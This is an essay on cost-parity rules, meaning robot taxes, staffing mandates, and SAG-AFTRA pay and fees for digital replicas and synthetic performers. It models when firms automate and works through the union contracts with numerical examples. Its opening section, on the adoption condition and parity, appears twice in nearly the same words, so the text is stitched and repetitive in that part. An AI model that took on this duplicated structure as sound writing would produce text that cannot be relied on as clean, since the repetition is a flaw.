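# Rules that make automation cost as much as human labor, and whether they slow AI deployment

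## What a cost-parity rule is and how it changes the decision to automate

Under the 2025 commercials contract of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, an advertiser that has signed the contract may make a commercial with a digital replica (a computer-made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness) without calling the performer to the studio. The advertiser normally owes the performer at least one and a half session fees for each such commercial, plus the fees for running it, according to the union's summary of the contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). A session fee is the union's minimum pay for one recording or filming session.

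The payment is an example of a cost-parity rule, which is a law, contract term or tax that removes all of the saving from using a machine in place of a person (full parity) or part of it (partial parity). Most advocates of such rules want to protect jobs and pay. When SAG-AFTRA's board approved the commercials contract, it described the aim as a level playing field and an end to the "economic advantages" of AI-generated performers. Some advocates also want to slow automation. Whether a rule does so depends a good deal on why the firm wanted the machine.

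### The adoption condition

A firm that can give a piece of work either to a person or to a machine will choose the machine when

b + w − c − t > 0.

Here w is the full cost of the human for that piece of work: the wage, payroll tax, benefits, and whatever else the firm spends because a person is present, such as an actor's travel. The cost of the machine for the same work, c, includes buying or renting it, running it, and integrating it into the firm's existing operations. The cost of integration is easy to underestimate. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan attributes the slow spread of AI among businesses to the difficulty of integration and uncertainty about cost. He cites a May 2026 US Census Bureau survey in which only 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees, and 20 percent of firms with fewer than 20, used AI in any business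 function.

The letter b stands for how much more the machine's work is worth to the firm than the person's. It is negative when the machine does the job worse. Finally, t is the cost that the rule adds to using the machine. Usually t is money, such as a fee, a tax, or the wage of an employee the machine does not need. It can also include time and risk, which the firm has to put a price on. For example, under the 2026 film and television contract, a producer who wants an AI-generated character in a human role has to bargain with the union first. The union expects bargaining to take about a month, and arbitration may follow, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*.

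If a worker costs w = 100 and a machine costs c = 20, automating saves the firm 80. With no rule, the firm automates unless the machine's work is worth over 80 less than the worker's. Under full parity, the rule adds a charge of t = 80 to the machine's cost, so the firm automates only if the machine's work is better. Between these two cases, each increase of 1 in t reduces the shortfall the firm will accept by 1.

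| Rule | Added cost t | Saving left | Firm automates if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | −80 |
| Machine pays the human's payroll tax (15 of the 100) | 15 | 65 | −65 |
| Firm owes the human's pay anyway (60 of the 100) | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| Full parity | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The payroll-tax row roughly matches a proposal by Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. In an interview described in The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026), he proposed that a firm pay the same payroll tax on a unit of labor whether a human or a robot delivers it. This would equalize the tax but leave the saving on wages, so it is a weak form of partial parity. In an essay quoted in Pringle's *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (2026), Gates himself expected a tax on robots and on AI tokens (the units of text or data that an AI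 model processes) to slow the move away from human labor only "a little".

In the row above full parity, the firm owes the performer the same pay whether or not it automates, but it can still save money because pay is only part of w. The commercials contract, for example, exempts a replica from the terms on rest periods, travel and working conditions, so the producer keeps whatever those would have cost. Automating can also cost more than using the performer. If pay made up 95 of the 100, the firm would owe 95 on top of the machine's 20, making the machine more expensive by 15. Whether automation saves money under an equal-pay rule therefore depends on the size of the other expenses.

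A fixed charge can also stop producing parity as the machine gets cheaper. If the machine's cost falls from 20 to 5 while the charge stays at 80, automating again saves 15. A charge defined as the full difference between the human's cost and the machine's would maintain parity, but a charge set in dollars per machine or per token would have to be raised repeatedly. Rajan wants a token tax that starts low and rises with experience, though his reason is to avoid choking off AI use early.

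Most firms have many tasks to think about, and some are harder to hand over than others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a firm of this sort. In their basic version the machine does each task exactly as well as the person, so b is zero, and the saving per task is w − c. The firm automates the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to integrate. It stops where the saving on the next task no longer covers the integration cost. (The model also counts the sales that a firm loses when laid-off workers spend less, which I leave out of the arithmetic here.)

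## What a cost-parity rule is and how it changes the decision to automate

An advertiser that has signed the 2025 commercials contract with SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, may make a commercial with a performer's digital replica instead of calling the performer to the studio. A digital replica is a computer-made copy of an identifiable performer's voice or likeness. For each such commercial, the advertiser normally owes the performer at least one and a half times the session fee, which is the union's minimum pay for one recording or filming session, plus the fees for running the commercial, according to the union's summary of the contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

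The payment is an example of a cost-parity rule, which is a law, contract term or tax that removes all of the saving from using a machine in place of a person (full parity) or some of it (partial parity). Most advocates of such rules want to protect jobs and pay. When SAG-AFTRA's board approved the commercials contract, the union said the contract was partly meant to create a level playing field and end the "economic advantages" of AI-generated performers. Some advocates also want to slow automation. Whether a rule slows it depends a good deal on why the firm wanted the machine.

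### The adoption condition

A firm that can give a piece of work either to a person or to a machine will choose the machine when

b + w − c − t > 0.

Here w is the full cost of the human for that piece of work, which includes the wage, payroll tax, benefits, and any other spending the firm incurs because a person is present, such as an actor's travel. The cost of the machine for the same work, c, covers buying or renting it, running it, and integrating it into the firm's existing operations. The cost of integration is easy to underestimate. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan says that difficult integration and uncertainty about cost are holding back AI in business. He cites a May 2026 US Census Bureau survey in which only 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees, and 20 percent of firms with fewer than 20, used AI in any business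 function.

The machine's extra value, b, is how much more its work is worth to the firm than the person's. It is negative when the machine does the job worse. Finally, t is the cost that the rule adds to using the machine. It is usually money, such as a fee, a tax, or the wage of an employee whom the machine does not need, but it can also be time and risk. Under the 2026 film and television contract, a producer who wants an AI-generated character in a human role has to bargain with the union first. The union expects the process to take about a month, including any arbitration, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. To include the wait and the chance of losing in t, the producer has to estimate their cost in money.

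Suppose a task costs w = 100 when a person does it and c = 20 when a machine does it. With no rule, automating saves 80, so the firm automates unless the machine's work is worth over 80 less than the person's. Full parity adds a charge of t = 80, which removes the saving, so the firm automates only if the machine's work is better. Between these two cases, each increase of 1 in t reduces by 1 the loss in value the firm will accept.

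| Rule | Added cost t | Saving left | Firm automates if b is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | −80 |
| Firm pays the human's payroll tax on the machine (15 of the 100) | 15 | 65 | −65 |
| Firm owes the human's pay anyway (60 of the 100) | 60 | 20 | −20 |
| Full parity | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The payroll-tax row roughly matches a proposal by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. In an interview described in The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026), he proposed that a firm pay the same payroll tax on a unit of labor whether a human or a robot delivers it. This equalizes the tax but leaves the wage saving intact, so it is a weak form of partial parity. In an essay quoted in Pringle's *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (2026), Gates expected a tax on robots and on AI tokens (the units of text or data that an AI model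 processes) to slow the move away from human labor "a little".

In the row for pay, the firm owes the performer the same pay either way, but it can still save money by automating because pay is only part of w. The commercials contract exempts a replica from the terms on rest periods, travel and working conditions, since a replica neither rests nor travels, and the producer saves whatever those would have cost. Automating can also cost more. If pay made up 95 of the 100, the firm would owe 95 on top of the machine's 20, making the machine more expensive by 15. Whether automation is cheaper under an equal-pay rule therefore depends on the other expenses.

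A fixed charge can also stop producing parity as machines get cheaper. Suppose a human costs 100, a machine costs 20, and the charge is 80. If the machine's cost falls to 5, automating saves 15. A charge defined as the whole gap between the human's cost and the machine's would adjust automatically, but a charge in dollars per machine or per token maintains parity only if somebody keeps raising it. Rajan wants a token tax that starts low and rises with experience, though his reason is to avoid impeding AI use.

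*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a firm that, like most, has many tasks, some harder to automate than others. In the basic version, the machine does each task exactly as well as the person, so b is zero and the saving per task is w − c. The firm automates the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to integrate. It stops when the saving on the next task no longer covers the integration cost. (The model also subtracts the sales a firm loses when the workers it lays off spend less, but this term is small for a firm with many competitors.) If the saving is 80 per task and the integration cost rises by 1.6 for every further percent of tasks, the firm automates half of them. A charge of 40 per automated task cuts that to a quarter. A charge of 80 cuts it to zero, because the machine's only advantage in this version is its lower cost.

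### What parity leaves in place

Real machines often offer more than a cost saving. Once the saving is gone, the decision depends only on b, and a firm may still want the machine for its speed, output, quality or the control it gives management. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that producers justify AI-generated performers by pointing to shots too dangerous or physically impossible for a human, even a stunt performer. A cost-parity rule doesn't affect that motive, because there was no human option whose cost it could match.

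Control matters most at the ports. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written from the labor side, reports that port employers want automated equipment partly to "blunt the effect of job actions", meaning strikes and slowdowns. A tax on cranes would not change that motive, but requiring employers to hire someone for each crane weakens it, because the new employee can strike too. In the condition, this requirement lowers b as well as raising t.

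The unit a rule charges for determines how much of the advantage of scale remains. An advertiser that must pay for each commercial owes fifty payments if it generates fifty commercials from one replica. A terminal that must provide one job per crane owes nothing extra when the crane moves twice as many containers, so the charge per container halves. Charging per machine therefore gives the operator a reason to get more out of each one.

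Parity stops firms from adopting machines that do worse work than a person but are cheap enough to be worth using anyway. Rajan draws a similar line in Chicago Booth Review. He argues that when firms adopt AI because it makes them more productive, they can cut prices and sell more, and the extra sales support jobs. He does not expect the same when firms adopt AI because it costs less in taxes than people do. But a machine that is worse by 30 and cheaper by 80 would leave the firm better off by 50, and full parity eliminates that gain. Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, was objecting to losses of this general kind when he called Gates's robot tax "protectionism against progress" in 2017. Gates replied, according to Pringle, that a richer society can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. The two disagree much more about the value of the work than about the effects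 of the tax.

### Four families of rule

Under replica pay, the type of rule in the opening example, the producer pays an identifiable performer for work that a copy does. Charges on synthetic substitutes apply to synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that seem to be real actors but are not recognizable as any identifiable person. Since there is no performer to pay, the money goes to a common fund, such as the union's benefit plans. The best-known proposal is the "Tilly tax", named after the AI actress Tilly Norwood. *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) describes it as a fee that would make synthetic performers cost as much as real ones.

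Staffing mandates set a minimum number of workers for a machine or operation, regardless of how many the technology needs. One example is a rule that requires two people on a train. Another is the 2025 promise by employers at American East and Gulf Coast ports to add a job for each semi-automated crane, a container-stacking crane that makes some moves by itself while a person controls or supervises the rest. Labor Notes points out that even with the added job, these cranes need less labor than ordinary ones, so the promise creates only partial parity.

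A robot tax can be charged on automation equipment, on its use or for the workers it replaces. The term also covers withdrawing a tax break for such equipment. Gates objects partly to a tax break, since an employer pays payroll tax on a new hire but can usually write off a robot immediately. The value of t depends on who is taxed. Congressman Greg Casar would tax the companies that provide AI, not their customers. A firm deciding whether to automate would then bear the tax only to the extent that its provider raised prices.

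### Rules that look similar

Under a ban, a firm may not automate no matter how much it is willing to pay. The port contract contains both a ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction" and a staffing mandate, which requires employers to provide the extra job for the partly automated cranes that are still allowed. If there are no fully automated terminals on the East Coast, that is some evidence about the ban, but very little about the cost of the added jobs.

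Consent rules let a person refuse a replica at any price. Here too, one contract contains both kinds of term, since the advertiser needs the performer's agreement to make a replica and must then pay the fee. If the contract required consent but set no minimum fee, a performer short of work might agree for very little, and the advertiser would keep nearly all the saving. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would give people ownership of their own voice and likeness, is a consent rule.

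Firms pay severance and buyouts once, to people who lose or give up a job. If a machine saves 80 a year and the departing worker gets 50, the firm recovers the payment in seven and a half months. A new company that never employed anyone for the task owes nothing, whereas a parity rule could charge it like any other firm. The "container royalty" at the ports is also compensation. Shippers have paid it to longshore workers by the ton since 1960 to offset the work lost to containers. A terminal choosing today between an ordinary crane and a semi-automated one will handle containers with either, so the royalty does not affect the choice.

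A general tax on profits, which people often propose alongside a robot tax, also falls outside the definition because t includes only charges that depend on automating the task. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that in their model a tax on capital income does not change the amount of automation. The tax takes a share of profit whichever way the firm does the work, so the option that earned more before tax still earns more after it.

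### Why a higher wage works the other way

If the human's cost rises from 100 to 110 and the machine's cost stays the same, the saving grows from 80 to 90, and the firm will accept a machine that is worse by up to 90. A rule that raises only w therefore encourages automation, although its supporters may want to help the same workers as supporters of a cost-parity rule.

There is good evidence that firms respond this way. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a working paper by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and four co-authors, links confidential US Census records on manufacturers to customs records for 1992 to 2021. The sample holds roughly 240,000 single-plant firms, and the economists count a firm as a robot adopter when it first imports industrial robots from Japan, Germany or Switzerland (Lichtenberg 2026, *Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate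 impact' on entry-level jobs*). A 10 percent rise in the minimum wage was associated with a rise of about 8 percent in the likelihood that a firm adopted robots.

States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways, so the study relies most on a narrower comparison between firms in counties on opposite sides of a state border, where local economies are similar but minimum wages differ. The estimated effect was 8.4 percent, and it held after controlling for firm size, age and industry and for state right-to-work laws.

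The 8 percent is relative to the average rate of adoption. If 50 firms in 10,000 would have bought robots anyway (an invented figure), then 54 do after a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage. That increase is modest, but the response to a given change in labor cost may be stronger than it looks, because many factory workers earn more than the minimum and these firms' average labor cost presumably rose by well under 10 percent. The study also counts only imports, so it misses any robot that a firm bought from a domestic seller. It did not measure what happened to the workers. Robert Seamans, one of its five authors, says in NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution* that the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful."

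Studies from other countries also link higher minimum wages to automation. Lichtenberg mentions Turkey, where medium and large firms adopted more robots after the minimum wage rose 33.5 percent in 2016, and China, where higher minimum wages between 2008 and 2012 made firms more likely to adopt robots. In Germany, plants with many manual workers doing routine tasks were the most likely to respond to the 2015 minimum wage.

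This is indirect evidence that cost-parity rules would reduce automation. It shows that the gap between w and c affects firms' decisions, and if widening the gap leads firms to adopt robots, narrowing it with a charge on the machine should prevent some adoption. Seamans drew that conclusion in 2017, when he opposed a robot tax because it would discourage firms from investing in robots. This is still an inference, because the economists observed changes in wages rather than in charges on machines, the machines were factory robots, and a firm may find it easier to escape a charge than a wage floor.

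Union contracts often change both the wage and the cost of automating. The 2025 port deal raised wages by 62 percent over six years and added a job per crane. The pay rise makes replacing a crane operator more attractive, but the added job makes it less so. The advertising contract largely avoids this problem because it sets the replica fee as a multiple of the session fee, so when the union wins a raise, the price of a replica rises too.

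### Delay, redirection and no effect

A cost-parity rule can delay automation, redirect it, or have no effect on it. Delay means that the covered firms adopt the machine later than they would have without the rule. Redirection means that the automation moves to another firm, place, task or technology.

The adoption condition gives a rough estimate of how long a rule might delay automation. Suppose the machine costs 20 throughout, does work worth 100 less than the person's today, and improves by 10 a year. Without a rule, the firm automates after about two years, when the gap drops below 80. Under full parity, it waits about ten years, until the gap has closed. The delay is t divided by the yearly improvement, which is 80 divided by 10, or eight years. The matching payroll tax of 15 delays automation by a year and a half. If the machine improves by 40 a year, full parity delays automation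 by two years and the payroll tax by four and a half months. If the machine never catches up with the person, the firm never automates under full parity, but while the rule is in force an observer cannot tell this from a long delay.

Cost-parity rules can redirect automation in several ways. A union contract binds only the producers who signed it, so an advertiser can look for one who did not. A tax on AI tokens gives firms a reason to buy them from abroad, which is why Rajan wants the tax to cover foreign providers. Producers can also switch to a different technology. Under the 2026 film contract, they are asked to show that a synthetic performer adds significant value even compared with a digital replica. A producer who gives up on the synthetic performer may well use a replica instead, which would not increase the share of the performance that a person gives on camera.

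A rule may have no effect because t is too small to matter, because firms ignore the rule, or because the machine is so much better that they pay and adopt it anyway. It may also have no effect because the machine is not yet good enough for anybody to want. This last possibility causes the most trouble in practice, because adoption stays low, just as it would if the rule worked. Two studio sources told TheWrap that film studios refused the Tilly tax in 2026 partly because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for them. If few synthetic performers appear in films over the next couple of years, that will not show that the contract kept them out.

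Automation can grow under a rule that is still slowing it. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it had, and Labor Notes expected other ports to follow despite the job requirement. Without that requirement, the port might have ordered more cranes or ordered them sooner.

Measuring the effect of a cost-parity rule requires a comparison group of similar firms that the rule doesn't cover, observed before and after it begins. If the rule delays automation, the covered firms fall behind the others and later catch up, while the others continue as before. If it redirects automation, the covered firms fall behind and adoption elsewhere rises above its earlier trend. If it has no effect, adoption in the two groups keeps moving together. It also helps to start observing well before the rule takes effect, because firms that expect it may buy automation early, and the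 lull afterward can be mistaken for a delay.

Redirection can distort the comparison group. Suppose there are 100 covered firms and 100 uncovered ones, with 30 in each group about to automate. After the rule takes effect, ten of those 30 covered firms lose the work to ten uncovered rivals, which automate to do it. That leaves 20 adoptions among covered firms and 40 among uncovered ones. A researcher who looks only at the difference between the groups will report that the rule prevented 20 adoptions, but the total is still 60, so the rule prevented none. The border comparison in the minimum-wage study is somewhat vulnerable to this error, since factories on either side of a state line may compete for the same orders. Researchers can avoid it by counting total adoptions or by adding a second comparison group that is too far away, or in too different a market, to pick up the displaced work.

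## Equal pay for digital replicas of performers

SAG-AFTRA first won pay for digital replicas in the film and television contract that ended its 118-day strike in November 2023. Drescher, then the union's president, and Crabtree-Ireland, its chief negotiator, told members that the deal contained "consent and compensation guardrails on the use of AI" for the first time. The union negotiated replica terms for commercials and video games in 2025, and its members approved a revised film and television contract in June 2026. In each contract, the terms are meant to make the producer pay roughly what the performer would have earned for doing the same work in person. The actual amounts vary widely, and in some cases a replica costs the producer more than the performer would.

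### From the scan to the residuals

Under SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the text of the first film deal, a producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice before a scan, or notice at hiring if there is less time than that, and get signed consent. If the actor is already working that day, the scan counts as work time. On any other day, the actor normally earns a day's pay for it.

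An actor's consent to be scanned doesn't cover every later use of the replica. The producer generally needs the actor to agree to a "reasonably specific description" of the use before putting the replica into footage or dialogue that the actor never recorded. If the producer wants to use the replica in a different film, they have to get new consent at that later point and negotiate a price no lower than the union's day rate. For a planned series such as a trilogy, the actor can agree at the outset.

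When a digital replica performs scenes that the actor would otherwise have performed in person, the producer estimates how many days the actor would have needed and owes the actor's daily rate for each. The replica's performance also counts toward residuals, the payments performers receive when a film or program is reused, for instance on a streaming service. The daily pay counts as wages, so the producer also owes pension and health contributions on it. The contribution rate for principal performers rose to 22 percent in September 2026, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)*.

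The estimate of days leaves out overtime and idle days between working days, so an actor can earn much less for a replica's work than for the same work in person. Suppose an actor has scenes on Monday and Thursday, and the contract requires the producer to pay for Tuesday and Wednesday too. The actor would earn four days' pay for working in person but only two days' pay for the use of a replica.

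The producer pays nothing extra when a replica does scenes the actor could have done within the time already paid for. The actor's own extra work would have been free too, so this exemption saves the producer less than it appears to. The pay rule also doesn't cover stunts too dangerous for a human or scenes where nobody could recognize the performer, such as those with a masked character. The exemption for masked characters seems to me the larger gap, since people do perform in masks.

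### What the later contracts changed

In commercials, advertisers pay the 1.5 session fees on top of the usual use fees for running the commercial and holding fees for keeping it available (full contract, SAG-AFTRA, 2025). They may credit one of the session fees toward the use fees. Ordinary session fees can be credited in the same way, according to a union FAQ (SAG-AFTRA, 2025), so a replica still costs half a session fee more than an ordinary session.

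The commercials contract lets performers agree to more in advance than the film contract does. When first hired, a performer can consent to a described use of the replica in future commercials for the same advertiser and product line, as long as they go into production within the original commercial's maximum period of use, now 24 months. The advertiser must delete the replica within 90 days after that period ends, unless the performer agrees otherwise.

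Video game performers won their terms on digital replicas after a strike of nearly a year. A producer pays one session fee for every 300 lines that a voice replica generates, at about ten words a line, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech Technology* (2025). If the game contains a replica that generates dialogue during play, the minimum payment is 7.5 times scale, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract* (2025).

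*SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025), by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, describes two gaps in the game contract. First, except for live dialogue, the price of an "independently created" replica is negotiable. A producer makes this kind of replica from material recorded outside the contract, such as a podcast interview, or by typing the performer's name into an AI tool. Second, the replica terms appear not to apply if a replica is not "objectively identifiable" as the performer. The firm expects more producers to consider AI for its "potential cost savings", partly because of the negotiable rates.

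The 2023 film contract let producers bargain freely over independently created replicas. The 2026 contract sets the day rate as a minimum and adds residuals, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The summary leaves unclear whether the minimum rises with the amount of work. If it doesn't, a replica that fills a five-day role could cost as little as one day's pay.

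The 2026 contract also clarifies that the same consent and pay rules apply to replicas made without a scan. Producers can now build a replica from footage they shot for the film itself, but the earlier definitions relied on the actor's physical participation in making one. Without the clarification, better software might have let producers avoid the payment by skipping the scan.

Other additions protect the union's bargaining position. If a replica requires the performer's consent, the producer may not use it during a strike in which the performer could refuse to work. A producer who sells a replica remains responsible for it unless the union approves the buyer. The strike clause affects the decision to automate because a replica that a studio could use during a strike would be worth more to it than the wages saved.

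| Type of replica | Pay for the replica's work | Compared with the performer's own pay |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television, made by the employer | Daily rate for the estimated days | Equal, or less if the performer would have had overtime or paid idle days |
| Film and television, independently created (2026) | At least the day rate | Depends on the bargain and the length of the role |
| Commercials | 1.5 session fees per commercial | Half a fee more |
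| Video games, prerecorded voice | One session fee per 300 lines | Depends on how fast the performer records |
| Video games, independently created | Negotiable, except for live dialogue | Depends on the bargain |

The game rate is the hardest to compare with human pay. A replica costs one session fee per 300 lines, which is half what an actor earns for those lines when recording 150 per session, and twice what an actor earns when recording 600. Within one game, a replica could therefore cost more than an actor for short battle cries and less for long emotional scenes.

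### When a replica costs more than the performer

To see when a producer gains from a replica, let s be the session fee and o the on-costs, which are whatever else the producer spends because a person comes to work (travel, meals, set time, facilities). The human costs w = s + o. The replica costs c to make and run, and the contract adds k session fees, so t = ks. The adoption condition becomes

b + (s + o) − c − ks > 0,

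which simplifies to

b + o − c − (k − 1)s > 0.

Use fees don't affect the choice between a live performer and a replica, because the advertiser owes them either way. If the replica payment equals the session fee (k = 1), the session fee doesn't affect the choice either, and the producer only has to compare the on-costs with the cost of the replica. In commercials k = 1.5, so the replica must also save enough to cover an extra half session fee.

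For illustration, if a session fee is $800, benefit contributions of 23.5 percent bring the total, s, to $988, and the extra half fee is $494. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age* (Marcus, Isselin and Faro, 2025) gives a lower contribution rate of 19.95 percent for companies that authorize the advertisers' committee to bargain for them.

A voice-over has low on-costs. Suppose that studio time costs $150, that generating the voice costs $50, and that the two recordings are equally good. The performer then costs the advertiser $1,138 in total and the replica $1,532, a difference of $394. Even if generating the voice were free, the replica would cost $344 more. The performer stays cheaper as long as the on-costs are below half a fee. The separate contract for audio commercials (SAG-AFTRA, 2025) also uses the multiple of 1.5, so the result there should be similar.

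Suppose the commercial needs an actor on a distant beach. Flights, a hotel, the set and the crew cost $9,000, and the performer's $988 fee brings the total to $9,988. A convincing visual replica costs $3,000, and the performer's $1,482 fee for its use brings that total to $4,482. The advertiser saves $5,506 by using the replica, even though it pays the performer 50% more.

The second result depends on canceling the shoot. If three other actors still have to go to the beach, the advertiser still pays for the crew and the set, and replacing one actor might save only $1,500 in travel. The advertiser then loses $1,994 by using the replica. But if the shared costs of the shoot are $30,000 and the advertiser replaces all four actors, it loses $1,994 on each and saves the $30,000, for a net gain of $22,024. An equal-pay rule can therefore discourage an advertiser from replacing one performer while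 leaving a strong reason to replace the whole cast.

Better working conditions for performers can also make replicas more attractive to advertisers. For example, when a child works for three or more school days, the advertiser has to provide a teacher, but the rules on employing minors do not apply to the child's replica. Each such improvement raises the cost of hiring a performer without raising the price of the replica, so it encourages automation in much the same way as a higher minimum wage. Tying the replica fee to the session fee solves this problem for pay, but not for the cost of teachers, rest periods or travel.

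The teacher, makeup artist and camera crew also get no share of the replica fee. In the beach example, most of the money the advertiser saves would otherwise have gone to them, the airline and the hotel.

### When somebody else would have done the work

When the choice is between a performer and that performer's own replica, the fee compensates the person who loses the work. But often the person who loses the work is not the one who was copied.

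The pay formula for digital replicas seems to give actors nothing for foreign-language dubbing, because it counts the working days a replica replaces. An American actor who speaks no Korean would never have recorded the Korean version, so the replica replaces zero days. The 2023 film contract let a producer adapt an actor's voice and lip movements to a foreign language without the actor's consent. The 2026 contract requires consent when a producer uses a replica for this in productions that begin filming in or after July 2027, so the actor can demand a fee in return. It gives no fee or veto to the Korean voice actor who would have had the job.

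Under the commercials contract, payment for a dead performer's replica goes to the estate. In the contract's example, a performer agreed while alive that her replica could float through the air to advertise a light yogurt. After her death, the advertiser may show her on a magic carpet, because that is close enough to what she agreed to. To show her meditating on a mountain, it needs her representative's consent and must pay her estate the usual 1.5 session fees plus use and holding fees. A living actor the advertiser could have hired instead gets nothing. The fee keeps the replica from being a cheap substitute, but an extra half session fee may not deter an advertiser who wants a famous face.

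Background actors need a different kind of protection, since producers can copy one actor hundreds of times to fill a crowd. Under the 2023 film contract, producers pay a background actor for the scan but owe no further fee when the replica fills out a crowd in the same film. If the replica takes a principal role, the actor earns principal pay and residuals. The contract protects jobs by setting a minimum number of background actors whom producers must hire on union terms for a scene. Replicas don't count toward that minimum, and producers may not use a replica to avoid hiring the person they copied. The rules exempt "tiling", an older technique in which a producer repeats footage of a group to make it look larger.

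Similarly, the commercials contract requires an advertiser to employ 45 registered extras before it can fill the crowd with unregistered people, and replicas do not count toward the 45. In a stadium scene with 300 people, the rule secures 45 jobs, and the other 255 people could be unregistered extras or replicas. The advertiser pays the replica fee per commercial, apparently no matter how many times the replica appears, so the fee gives it little reason to hire 255 people instead. The head count protects jobs better than equal pay does here, but only the 45 jobs it covers.

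A star who licenses a replica for many jobs poses the opposite problem, because the union minimum is far below the star's price. For example, a star who charges $100,000 for a day's work and has time for 20 jobs a year earns $2 million. With a replica, the same star might take 60 jobs at $60,000 each and earn $3.6 million. Each client would pay much less than before, but still far more than the union minimum. Some of the 40 additional jobs would otherwise have gone to less famous performers. The limits on advance consent slow this down, but a star who wants the work can keep giving consent.

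There is already a market for digital replicas of performers' voices. In August 2024 SAG-AFTRA made an agreement with Narrativ, a company that connects advertisers with performers willing to license their voices. The performers set their own prices, at or above the union minimum for audio commercials, and approve each advertisement.

Equal pay thus protects the person copied much more reliably than the person who would otherwise have been hired. The second person benefits when the minimum fee deters the producer from using a replica, as in the voice-over example. If an unknown actor's replica costs more than a living unknown actor, the living one keeps the job. That protection fails when the producer wants a replica of someone famous, or when the on-costs of hiring a living actor are high.

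Equal pay for a replica also depends on whether the contract covers the production. Union rules forbid members to license a replica for nonunion work in a field that a SAG-AFTRA contract covers, so producers can't avoid the fee that way. Nonmembers can license theirs for less. California's AB 2602 voids a replica clause that lacks a reasonably specific description of the use if the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *New SAG-AFTRA 2025 Interactive Media Agreement Approved by Members* (2025). The law helps nonunion performers understand the deal but sets no minimum price. A producer could also switch to a synthetic performer, which is covered by other terms.

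### Uses and disputes so far

The best-known dispute involved this split between the person copied and the people who lose work. In May 2025 Epic Games added an AI Darth Vader to its game Fortnite that could talk with players in the voice of James Earl Jones. Jones had died the previous September, and his estate had agreed to the use of his voice. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such complaints, alleging that Epic's subsidiary Llama Productions had replaced union performers' work without giving notice or bargaining. The union supported the estate's right to license the voice, but objected on behalf of the actors who had imitated Jones's Vader in earlier games.

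The new game contract was not yet in force, so the case offers little evidence of how producers behave under its terms. It does suggest that those terms would not have helped the imitators, since any replica fee would have gone to the estate and they would still have lost the work. The contract might not have covered the voice at all. According to Davis+Gilbert, the rules on independently created replicas apply to performers who worked under a union contract in the previous three years, which would exclude many dead performers.

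I also doubt the price would have deterred Epic. If scale here means the same session fee, 7.5 times scale equals the charge for 2,250 prerecorded lines, and an audience as large as Fortnite's could get through that many very quickly. No human imitator could have talked with all those players at once, so matching human performers' pay would not have removed Epic's reason to use a replica.

The 2024 film *Alien: Romulus* used the likeness of Ian Holm, who died in 2020, with his family's approval. Its director, Fede Álvarez, said that recreating Holm took dozens of people as well as an actor to give the performance, and cost more than hiring an actor. Filming finished before the 2023 contract took effect, so this case is also evidence about motives and costs, not about the rule's effect. Generating a face has also become much cheaper since then.

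The producer did not choose a replica to save on a performer's pay in either case. But famous examples are a poor guide to the whole industry, because a cheap replica of an unknown voice actor in a regional radio commercial would probably never make the news. The fee should matter most for uses like that.

Better evidence may come from the game contract. Within 90 days of a game's release, the producer must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The union wants the reports for enforcement, but researchers could also use them for a rough test of the rule. Prerecorded replicas made under the contract have a fixed price per line, while the price of independently created ones is negotiable. If producers mostly use independently created replicas, and pay less for them, the fixed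 price is probably shifting automation toward them. If producers use few replicas of either kind, the fee may be discouraging their use, or the voices may not yet be good enough. Comparing the reports with data on games made outside the contract would help show which explanation is right.

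## Charges and conditions for wholly synthetic performers

A synthetic performer copies no identifiable person, so a union that wants synthetics to cost as much as actors has to decide who should receive the money and estimate what an actor would have been paid. SAG-AFTRA managed this for commercials in 2025, and advertisers now owe a charge to the union's benefit plans for using synthetics. The union wanted a similar charge for film and television in 2026, but the studios refused. The two sides agreed instead that a producer who wants a synthetic in a human role has to bargain with the union and show what the synthetic adds.

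The film proposal was called the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, a character that its creator, Eline Van der Velden, had promoted as an actress. In September 2025, Van der Velden said that a talent agency would soon represent the character, and many actors objected.

### Which characters count

The commercials contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed with the advertisers' committee counts a character as a synthetic performer only if it seems human, copies nobody identifiable, and isn't voiced by a human. According to the Association of Talent Agents, the 2026 film contract has nearly the same definition and adds the condition that the producer has hired no human for the role.

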